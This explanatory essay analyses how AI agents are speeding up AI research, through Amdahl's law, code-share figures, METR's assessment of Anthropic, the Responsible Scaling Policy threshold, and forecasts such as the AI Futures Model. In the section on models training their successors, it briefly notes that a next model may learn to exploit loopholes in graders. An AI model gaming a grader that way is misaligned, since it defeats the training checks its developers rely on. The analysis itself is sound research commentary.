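A model can use extra computation to reason for longer before acting, make several attempts, or run as several agents at once. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance that at least one works. The real gain is often smaller because repeated attempts are rarely independent.

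Someone or something also has to pick out the successful attempt. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a language model to give whole attempts detailed scores and rank them. This ranking produced leading results on coding, robotics and medical benchmarks without further training.

Running agents in parallel helps most when the work divides into independent parts, such as ten hypotheses that each need a separate experiment. It helps much less with debugging in which each step depends on the last. The industry can do more of both kinds of work each year because its capacity to run agents is growing. According to Epoch AI, that capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

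METR researchers suggested in December 2026 that some models gain more than others from producing more tokens, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, part of what a new generation gains from training is the ability to make better use of a larger token budget.

### Tools, agent software and memory

Agent software determines which tools a model can use, what it sees after each action and when it stops. On long jobs, the software also has to manage memory, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and a job lasting several days produces far more logs and code than that. The software may save notes to files, summarize earlier work, or give side jobs to other agents that report back only their conclusions. The agents in *SCALECUA* keep a sliding window of recent screenshots, but their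 sessions stop after 50 turns and so don't test memory over several days.

Good memory management should let agents work longer and also make them more reliable, because a long record can itself cause mistakes, as it did in Zhao's arithmetic experiment.

The following comparisons each change one thing and hold another fixed:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training after pretraining | Pretraining loss | 127 for GPT-4o, 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3 on Anthropic's index |
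| Agent software | Claude Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's kernel task | Best speed-up rose from 190× to 427× |
| Agent software | Each of three models on 25 AutoLab tasks | Average scores changed by +0.20, +0.13 and −0.03 |
| Working time | Claude Fable 5 on the NanoGPT speedrun | 41% of the gap closed after one day, 82% by the end of a run of up to nine days |
| Number of attempts | Each model in FrontierCS | Best of five beat a single attempt by 6.72 to 21.04 points |
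| Model | Anthropic's training-speed task | Average speed-up rose from 4.0× with Opus 4 to 69.6× with Mythos 5 |

These results come from different tasks, so we can't use them to rank the causes. They show that software and working time can each double a score without any change in the model. But software that raises one model's score can leave another's unchanged or lower it slightly.

### Falling prices

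Extra attempts help in practice only if they are affordable. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The price falls 75-fold a year when models first reach a score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

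Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Roodman and Bye's estimate covers mathematics, science and games, so it may not apply to research tasks. A commenter on their article expected the full cost of finished work to fall much more slowly, because it includes retries, checking and human approval.

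A simple calculation shows why checking matters so much. If attempts are independent, an agent with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average, so:

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / p

Suppose an agent finds the cause of a failed training run 30% of the time, and each attempt costs $39. If the price falls 13-fold in a year, the same attempt will then cost $3. The table assumes the success rate and the cost of checking stay the same.

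| How the team checks each attempt | Cost per success now | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rerun, $1 | $133 | $13 |
| Half an hour of an engineer's time, $50 | $297 | $177 |
| A larger training run, $1,000 | $3,463 | $3,343 |

The cost per success falls by 90% with the automatic check but by only 3% with the training run, because there the team pays mostly for chips to run the experiment.

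### Models that help train their successors

Reinforcement learning needs many tasks and graders, and models can write both. In *SCALECUA*, language models work on live computers to create tasks and the programs that grade them, and the system tests each grader by running it. It also writes new tasks based on the results of earlier attempts. In *RLAR* (2026), an agent considers up to five ways to check an answer and writes a Python program for the best one. For tasks that depend on style or creativity, it instead searches a public website for an existing reward model, which is a model trained to score answers, and uses that.

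A better model can write harder tasks and more accurate graders, which help train a still better model. Mistakes can also pass from one model to the next. If a grader has a loophole, the next model may learn to exploit it, so *SCALECUA*'s test runs are an important safeguard.

The evidence that the loop works comes mostly from small-scale experiments. *SCALECUA* used models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, model-written scores helped other models learn from fewer attempts, but this was in robotics and mathematics, where success is fairly easy to check.

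Models clearly do much of the work at the largest companies, but it is harder to tell how much this improves their successors. Even METR, which saw Anthropic's internal evidence, found several plausible interpretations for much of the redacted material.

### Whether the growth was a one-time gain

One argument that the fast growth of 2024 to 2026 can't last is that reinforcement learning at first used only a small part of companies' training computation, so they could expand it very quickly. A company that uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by raising the share to half. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's whole computing budget. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, the next tenfold increase would take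 20 to 25 months, ignoring improvements in chips. If this argument is right, the time horizon should go back to doubling about every seven months in 2026 or 2027.

That had not happened by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. Faisal notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

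*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments on LessWrong, separates the trends by company. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in late 2025, so Anthropic may have expanded reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. On this reading, each company sped up only once, which supports part of the one-time argument. But the argument also predicts that progress should eventually slow, and OpenAI's stayed roughly steady at the faster pace.

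The forecast of a slowdown has failed so far, but the reasoning behind it could still be right, because a change in pretraining may have hidden the slowdown. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, about when its gains from reinforcement learning might have started to shrink. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that this was also a one-time gain, since OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. *Techkoll* reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. Pretraining may have made up for the smaller gains from reinforcement learning, but METR's suggestion about how models use extra tokens could also explain this.

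### Whether Mythos Preview was just a bigger model

On Anthropic's index, Claude Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two months. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives chance and an unusually large increase in training computation as the two most plausible explanations. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times as large. If so, Anthropic made progress sooner than it otherwise would have, and can't keep increasing computation at that rate.

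The price is weak evidence of size, however, because companies may be able to briefly charge a premium when they first reach a new level of performance, as Roodman and Bye suggest. The jump on METR's tests was also smaller than the essay's forecast, which put time horizons at around 40 hours at 50% success and six hours at 80%. METR measured 17.4 and 3.1 hours for an early version. Even so, the 80% horizon was more than two and a half times that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier.

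Anthropic's later models provide a better test of whether Mythos Preview was only larger. If it was, they should have improved at the old rate from a higher starting point. dprkay finds that METR's data on Anthropic's models fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Greater size may therefore explain the jump, but not the faster progress afterward. Possible causes of that faster progress include help from Mythos itself and a late expansion of reinforcement learning.

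### Which tasks should come first

These causes suggest that research tasks that can be checked quickly should become automatable first. A ten-minute check can grade 1,008 attempts one after another in the time a week-long training run takes to grade one. Tasks with quick checks therefore give a model much more practice during training and let an agent try more ideas when it is doing the research. Their cost per success also falls almost as fast as the price of the model.

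Models should therefore become capable early at writing code with good tests and running small experiments, then at debugging where a rerun can confirm the cause, and last at making decisions about large training runs or research directions. Newsroom America similarly reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is hard to apply where success is slow to confirm. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at engineering for large groups of graphics chips within a few years, but doesn't expect this to make the models themselves dramatically different.

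The results so far mostly follow this order, with fast progress on speeding up code and slow progress on research judgment. In OpenAI's records, however, agents did far worse at writing serving code, much of which tests can check, than at monitoring training runs, where a missed problem may not show up for days. A task's difficulty therefore depends only partly on how easily someone can check it. Serving code may also be harder to check than it seems, because a test that covers the whole system can be slow and expensive to run.

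## From automated tasks to faster research

As agents take over more research tasks, research should go faster, but often by much less than the number of automated tasks suggests. Suppose a research team used to spend 100 hours a week on 20 kinds of task. Agents now write 90% of its code. They have also taken over eight of the 20 tasks, mostly short ones such as repairing data pipelines, which used to take 26 of the 100 hours. Four common measures of AI's contribution give very different figures for this team:

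| Measure | Value for this team |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 90% |
| Share of tasks automated | 40% |
| Share of working time automated | 26% |
| Research speed-up | 1.35 times at most |

The research speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities advance than they would without help from AI. It determines how much sooner better models arrive, and it is the hardest of the four to measure.

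### Amdahl's law

The last row of the table comes from Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel.

Let a project take one unit of time, and let f be the share of that time spent on tasks that AI makes s times as fast. The other tasks still take 1 − f, while the faster ones now take f/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

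speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If the automated tasks take no time, f/s is zero and the speed-up is 1/(1 − f). Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. If f were also 26%, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. For research to go 1.9 times as fast, f would have to be 1 − 1/1.9, or about 47%.

| Share of working time automated | Speed-up if the tasks take no time | Speed-up if they take a tenth as long |
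|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| 47% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 4 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |

Automating the first half of the work can at most double the speed of research. Increasing the automated share from 90% to 95% can also double it, from 10 to 20 times the original speed, but only if the automated tasks take almost no time.

Agents also speed up tasks that people still lead. If they cut the time for 26% of the work by 90%, halve it for another 65% and don't help with the remaining 9%, the work takes 0.026 + 0.325 + 0.09 = 0.441 of the original time, which makes it about 2.3 times as fast. These time savings are hypothetical, but by Anthropic's ratings AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the company's work. A speed-up well above 1.35 times is therefore possible even if Claude leads only 26% of the work.

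### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that a team keeps doing the same mix of tasks, but people do more of a task when it takes less time. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example from one of METR's interviews at Anthropic. Coding an idea once took up to two days, so researchers skipped some experiments. With AI help, they now try far more ideas. If the extra experiments lead to useful discoveries, research speeds up by more than the formula predicts.

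Limited computing power reduces how much automation speeds up research. An agent can write the code for an experiment in ten minutes, but the training run still takes as long as before. If a team can implement ten ideas a week instead of two, but has enough chips to test only four, it can test twice as many ideas as before rather than five times as many.

Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who led the original time-horizon paper, cites a rough formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that takes this into account:

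research speed-up = (labor speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If researchers work 2.3 times as fast and computing power stays the same, research as a whole goes only about 1.6 times as fast. This estimate depends on assumed exponents for how much labor and computing power each matter, which nobody has measured precisely.

People must also be able to use the time they save. The hypothetical team finishes 1.35 times as many projects only if it can put all 26 freed hours into the other 12 tasks. An engineer who used to repair data pipelines may not be much help in choosing a research direction. Some of the freed time goes to checking the agents' work.

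### Ninety percent of the code

Tom's Hardware reported earlier in 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and noted that such figures were self-reported and unaudited. Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September, according to an Infobae article on Anthropic's October securities filing.

These shares don't measure how much time people saved. Claude would write 90% of the code if engineers handed over nine-tenths of their programming and the total amount of code stayed the same. It would also write 90% if engineers still wrote as much code themselves as before and agents added nine lines for each of theirs, but then the engineers would have saved no time.

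Anthropic also reported that the amount of code merged per contributor each day in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times that in 2021 to 2024. It warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because line counts measure quantity rather than quality. According to Infobae, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

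The jump from eight to 45 is surprisingly large, since output per person had been growing much more slowly. By Kwa's account, it was 2.5 times the earlier level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. If people wrote a tenth of a 45-fold total, they would be writing 4.5 times as much code without Claude as they did in 2024. Claude's share may therefore be well above 90%, or the company may count code differently in the two figures. Longer code for the same purpose could also explain part of the jump.

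### What an eightfold rise in code implies

Kwa estimated how much more research Anthropic's staff do if they produce eight times as much code. He expressed this as "researcher uplift". An uplift of three means AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, three times as fast.

His simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists commonly use to relate output to inputs. If AI helps only with coding, it gives:

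uplift = M^β

M is the factor by which the amount of code increased, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa assumes that this share was half, so an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

This is more than the twofold limit under Amdahl's law when half the work gets faster, because in Kwa's model code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher can test five designs instead of spending days deciding which one is best. Under Amdahl's law, each project needs fixed amounts of code and other work. However fast coding became, researchers could finish at most twice as many projects, so they would need at most twice as much code.

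Kwa then varies how easily code can replace other work, using a number called the elasticity of substitution (σ). At σ = 0, projects need fixed proportions of each, as in Amdahl's law, and at σ = 1 the model becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. In the general model, where g is how many times as much code a person produces per hour of coding and U is the uplift:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

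The table gives Kwa's results for an eightfold rise in code and applies the same equations to a 45-fold rise.

| σ | Code per hour, 8-fold rise | Uplift, 8-fold rise | Code per hour, 45-fold rise | Uplift, 45-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 2.75 | 550× | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8× | 2.83 | 45× | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 2.91 | 23× | 12.2 |

For an eightfold rise in code output, the uplift hardly depends on σ. The better code substitutes for other work, the more time researchers spend coding, and the less their coding speed must have risen to produce that much. These two effects on the uplift nearly cancel when output rises about 7.4 times. At 45 times they don't, and the uplift could be anything from under 4 to over 12, so the larger rise is much less informative.

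All these estimates assume that a line of new code is as useful as a line of old code. Kwa considers several reasons why it may not be:

- AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. Allowing for this, he gets an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66.
- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, tasks done with AI involved between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. If Anthropic's new code is longer by 1.83 times, near the middle of that range, and AI also helps less with important code, the uplift is only 1.84 to 2.08.
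- People may write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.
- Writing code with AI may be fun, so people may do more of it than is useful.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, but some of his colleagues disagree. One suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it is worth very little, the real increase in code may be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of 1.6.

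A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang also suggests that writing much more code has little effect on finished work. According to MIT Sloan, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. These 2.8-fold and 1.3-fold rises fit Kwa's simple formula if β is about 0.25. With that β, an eightfold rise in code would give an uplift of 1.7. The comparison is rough, because 180% is the highest figure in the study and releasing software isn't the same as making a discovery.

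Under Greenblatt's formula, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 gives a research speed-up of 1.77, and doubling research speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa thinks this difference between the uplift in labor and the speed-up of research as a whole probably explains why Anthropic wrote in April that AI's effect was "well short" of doubling its progress.

### Trials and surveys

In early 2025, METR directly measured how AI affects programming speed. It randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for, then compared how long the tasks took with and without AI allowed. According to Kwa, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The tools used models of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation, so the result doesn't show how the models of late 2026 affect speed. However, the developers' misjudgment is a reason to treat later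 surveys with caution.

In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) presented new data on how AI speeds up software developers. According to Kwa, developers had by then become so reluctant to work without AI that METR could not run another randomized trial. The developers who benefit most from AI are probably also the most likely to refuse, so a trial of those who remained could understate its effect. METR also surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who estimated their own uplift from AI at around a factor of two.

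Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In a March 2026 survey, the median respondent estimated that AI had increased their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having each technical employee work four times as fast without it. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely.

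In October, staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, reporting an average gain of about 12 times from the most capable internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa. Someone who finishes a week's programming in an afternoon may report a huge gain, even if they would otherwise have skipped the job.

Surveys can also understate AI's effect if the questions are too coarse. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because its sample was too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion about risk only because other evidence supported it. It added that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI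 could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates.

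METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on its team agreed with the central estimate.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025, dating unreleased models from when most employees got access. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

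Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in speed, could also explain the data from the public models alone. Including the newer, unreleased models makes that explanation less likely and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Brinsa explains that the confidence interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, the recent rate would also look faster by comparison.

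When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth and make the 1.9 estimate for Anthropic too high. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would give less reason to doubt that estimate.

Benchmarks can also miss improvements that matter for research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an unreleased model, Model 2, that scored only 1.5 points higher on AECI, equal to about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

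### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The 1.9-fold figure includes every cause of faster progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not one of them, but one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. For October 2026, it guesses that AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and calls this guess substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

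These figures imply that AI speeds up research by a factor of roughly 1.6. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Without AI, the rate would be 1.18, and 1.9/1.18 is about 1.6. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to automate about 38% of the work completely to produce this speed-up, rather than the 47% needed for a speed-up of 1.9.

Most of this gain seems to come from AI helping researchers rather than working alone. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. However, researchers described early "signs of life".

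Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company told METR that the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR also never used the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

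METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. The disclosure makes the assessment easier to trust, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment for the share of the acceleration due to AI, because benchmark scores alone can't show why progress sped up.

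### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra worked backward from a doubling of progress to the help researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

1. AI capabilities depend on both training computation and better methods. If methods normally account for half of progress and growth in computation stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast for progress to double. If they account for two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
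2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labor speed-up must be the square of the improvement in methods, or about four to nine times.
3. Researchers have already used up easy ideas faster than usual, so each new one takes more work. This raises the required labor speed-up to perhaps ten times.

Cotra's answer is close to the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff polls, but the polls were informal, and modest changes to her assumptions would greatly alter the answer. Her calculation also assumes that AI caused the full doubling, so it gives a higher figure than it would with METR's 80% estimate. Kwa's conversion, which has no equivalent of Cotra's first and third steps, requires only a 3.5-fold labor speed-up for the same doubling. Both calculations imply that researchers are getting far more help than the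 overall pace of progress suggests.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Anthropic has committed to watching for a particular level of acceleration, set out in the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

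Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included an updated threshold for automated AI research and development. Anthropic said then that it had not reached the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident of this than before. The company publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold.

The unpublished version, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from the unpublished figures for one leading indicator. METR thought "about two" would have been a more informative description of this result than "below two".

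METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so models can cross it while the risk is still low. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it.

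The disagreement is partly about how to treat the margin of error. The confidence interval for an estimate of 1.9 extends from well below two to well above it. Waiting until the whole interval is above two would greatly delay an early warning, but a company that acted whenever two was possible could have acted at an estimate of 1.5.

The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had an earlier, faster stretch, the ratio under its own rule would be lower than 1.9. The 1.4-fold estimate from all developers' models would also be well below the policy's threshold.

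The second condition can also be read in two ways. If AI must account for the whole doubling, METR's central figures fall short, since they imply a research speed-up of about 1.6. If overall progress only has to double with AI plausibly the main cause, a share of 80% clearly qualifies. In April, Anthropic described its standard as a sustained, "AI-attributable" doubling, which fits the stricter reading. Cotra's summary of the July policy uses the word "plausibly", which fits the looser reading better.

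## Forecasting when the remaining tasks will be automated

Most forecasts of when AI will take over the rest of AI research extend a measured trend until it reaches a level that the forecaster counts as full automation. The argument runs as follows:

1. The measured trend, such as the growth of time horizons, continues at about its present rate.
2. At some point on that trend, such as a horizon of one working month, models can do a researcher's whole job.
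3. Models do about as well at real research as they do on tests.
4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power or a deliberate pause, holds research back.
5. So AI will automate research at about the time the trend reaches that point.

The trend has held since 2019 and has sped up. Measurement error probably doesn't explain it, since ErnestScribbler's variations on METR's analysis barely changed the doubling time. But the rate could change. Companies may use up the quick gains from expanding reinforcement learning, and Nguyen and Fithian's results leave open how steeply difficulty rises for tasks that take weeks.

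A time horizon of a few weeks might be enough to automate a researcher if most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an idea Cotra explores in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). The main objection is that METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, which is only part of AI research. The podcast host Rob Wiblin adds in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that software engineering takes up less of researchers' time as agents take it over. He also points out that nobody knows how good AI has to be at the rest of the work. It might need the insight of the field's best researchers, or a very large number of fast, mediocre AI researchers might be enough.

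METR found that models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, which is the best evidence that test results carry over to real work. The best evidence against this is the gap Naam found between test horizons and companies' own records. Wiblin gives examples from work other than research, including a café in Stockholm whose AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but whose bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin thinks models are getting better at such work, but he knows of no test that shows whether the gap between messy and tidy tasks is shrinking.

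Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's faster progress rules out the strongest claims about how much computing power limits research. According to those claims, extra research labor achieves little unless computing power also grows faster, but progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in computing power. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, and researchers couldn't discover those methods any faster than the runs grow.

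### Working out a date

If the trend continues, a simple formula gives the date:

months until the target = doubling time × log2(target horizon / current horizon)

Suppose the leading models had a 50% horizon of 40 hours in mid-November 2026. This fits Faisal's description of models such as GPT-6 Astra as able to do tasks that take about a work week. A working month is about 167 hours, or 4.2 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 2.1 more times to reach it. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that would take a little over seven months. Going from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take 5.6 doublings.

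The table repeats the calculation for two horizons measured at work: the 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes from the curve fitted to OpenAI's October success rates, and the 80% horizon of about 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply.

| Starting horizon | Working month, doubling every 3.6 months | Working month, doubling every 7 months | Working year, doubling every 3.6 months | Working year, doubling every 7 months |
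|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (tests, 50% success) | June 2027 | January 2028 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| 2 hours 13 minutes (OpenAI's work, 50% success) | September 2028 | July 2030 | October 2029 | August 2032 |
| 12 minutes (OpenAI's work, 80% success) | October 2029 | July 2032 | November 2030 | August 2034 |

Starting from OpenAI's 50% horizon instead of the test horizon delays each date by 15 months at the faster rate and 29 months at the slower one. The delay is modest because exponential growth closes the 18-fold gap between the two horizons in about four doublings. Choosing a working year instead of a working month as the target adds 13 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one.

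The dates in the last two rows assume that horizons at work grow as fast as horizons on tests. But OpenAI's 50% horizon at work doubled about every five months between March and October. At that rate, it would reach a working month in June 2029 and a working year in December 2030.

### The AI Futures Project's model

A straight-line forecast leaves out the effect of AI on its own development. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), builds a scenario around this effect, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. Their organization, the AI Futures Project, later modeled the effect mathematically in the *AI Futures Model* (2025).

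The model uses effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding. This speeds up research and makes the software more efficient, which raises effective compute again. A second phase adds research taste. Once AI has better taste than people, it gets more out of each experiment, and progress speeds up further.

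Two milestones matter most for research. An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

The hardest step is deciding how capable an Automated Coder has to be. The project at first expressed this as a time horizon, but nobody knows how long it should be. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required from three years to one year, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. With these and other changes, his median date for an Automated Coder moved from late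 2029 to mid-2028.

By August, the project gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simplified version of this method, the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That again gives a date in the first half of 2028.

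METR's assessment of Anthropic in November sharply changed the forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They simulated many futures and kept only those with a speed-up of this size in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those simulations was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later.

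Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. For example, extending the growth in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending researchers' self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

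The February date is fragile because it relies on futures that had very low probability in the model. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. A result this surprising may mean that the model was wrong, that METR's estimate is too high, or both. If the model was wrong, the few futures that happened to match in November may not predict later progress accurately. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

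### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a similar feedback loop with eight parameters instead of 33. Its author, Kwa, objected that the then-current version of the AI Futures Project's model was too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. Changing one parameter, which controls whether successive doublings become easier, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

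Kwa's model doesn't use time horizons. It has two equations:

growth in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

Here S is software efficiency, C is computing power, L is human labor and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. L is divided by 1 − f because people work only on the remaining tasks, so at 75% automation each gets four times as much human labor. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

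In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly the automated share rises beyond that point. With v in the middle of Kwa's range, effective compute has to grow about 17-fold to raise the share from 50% to 73%.

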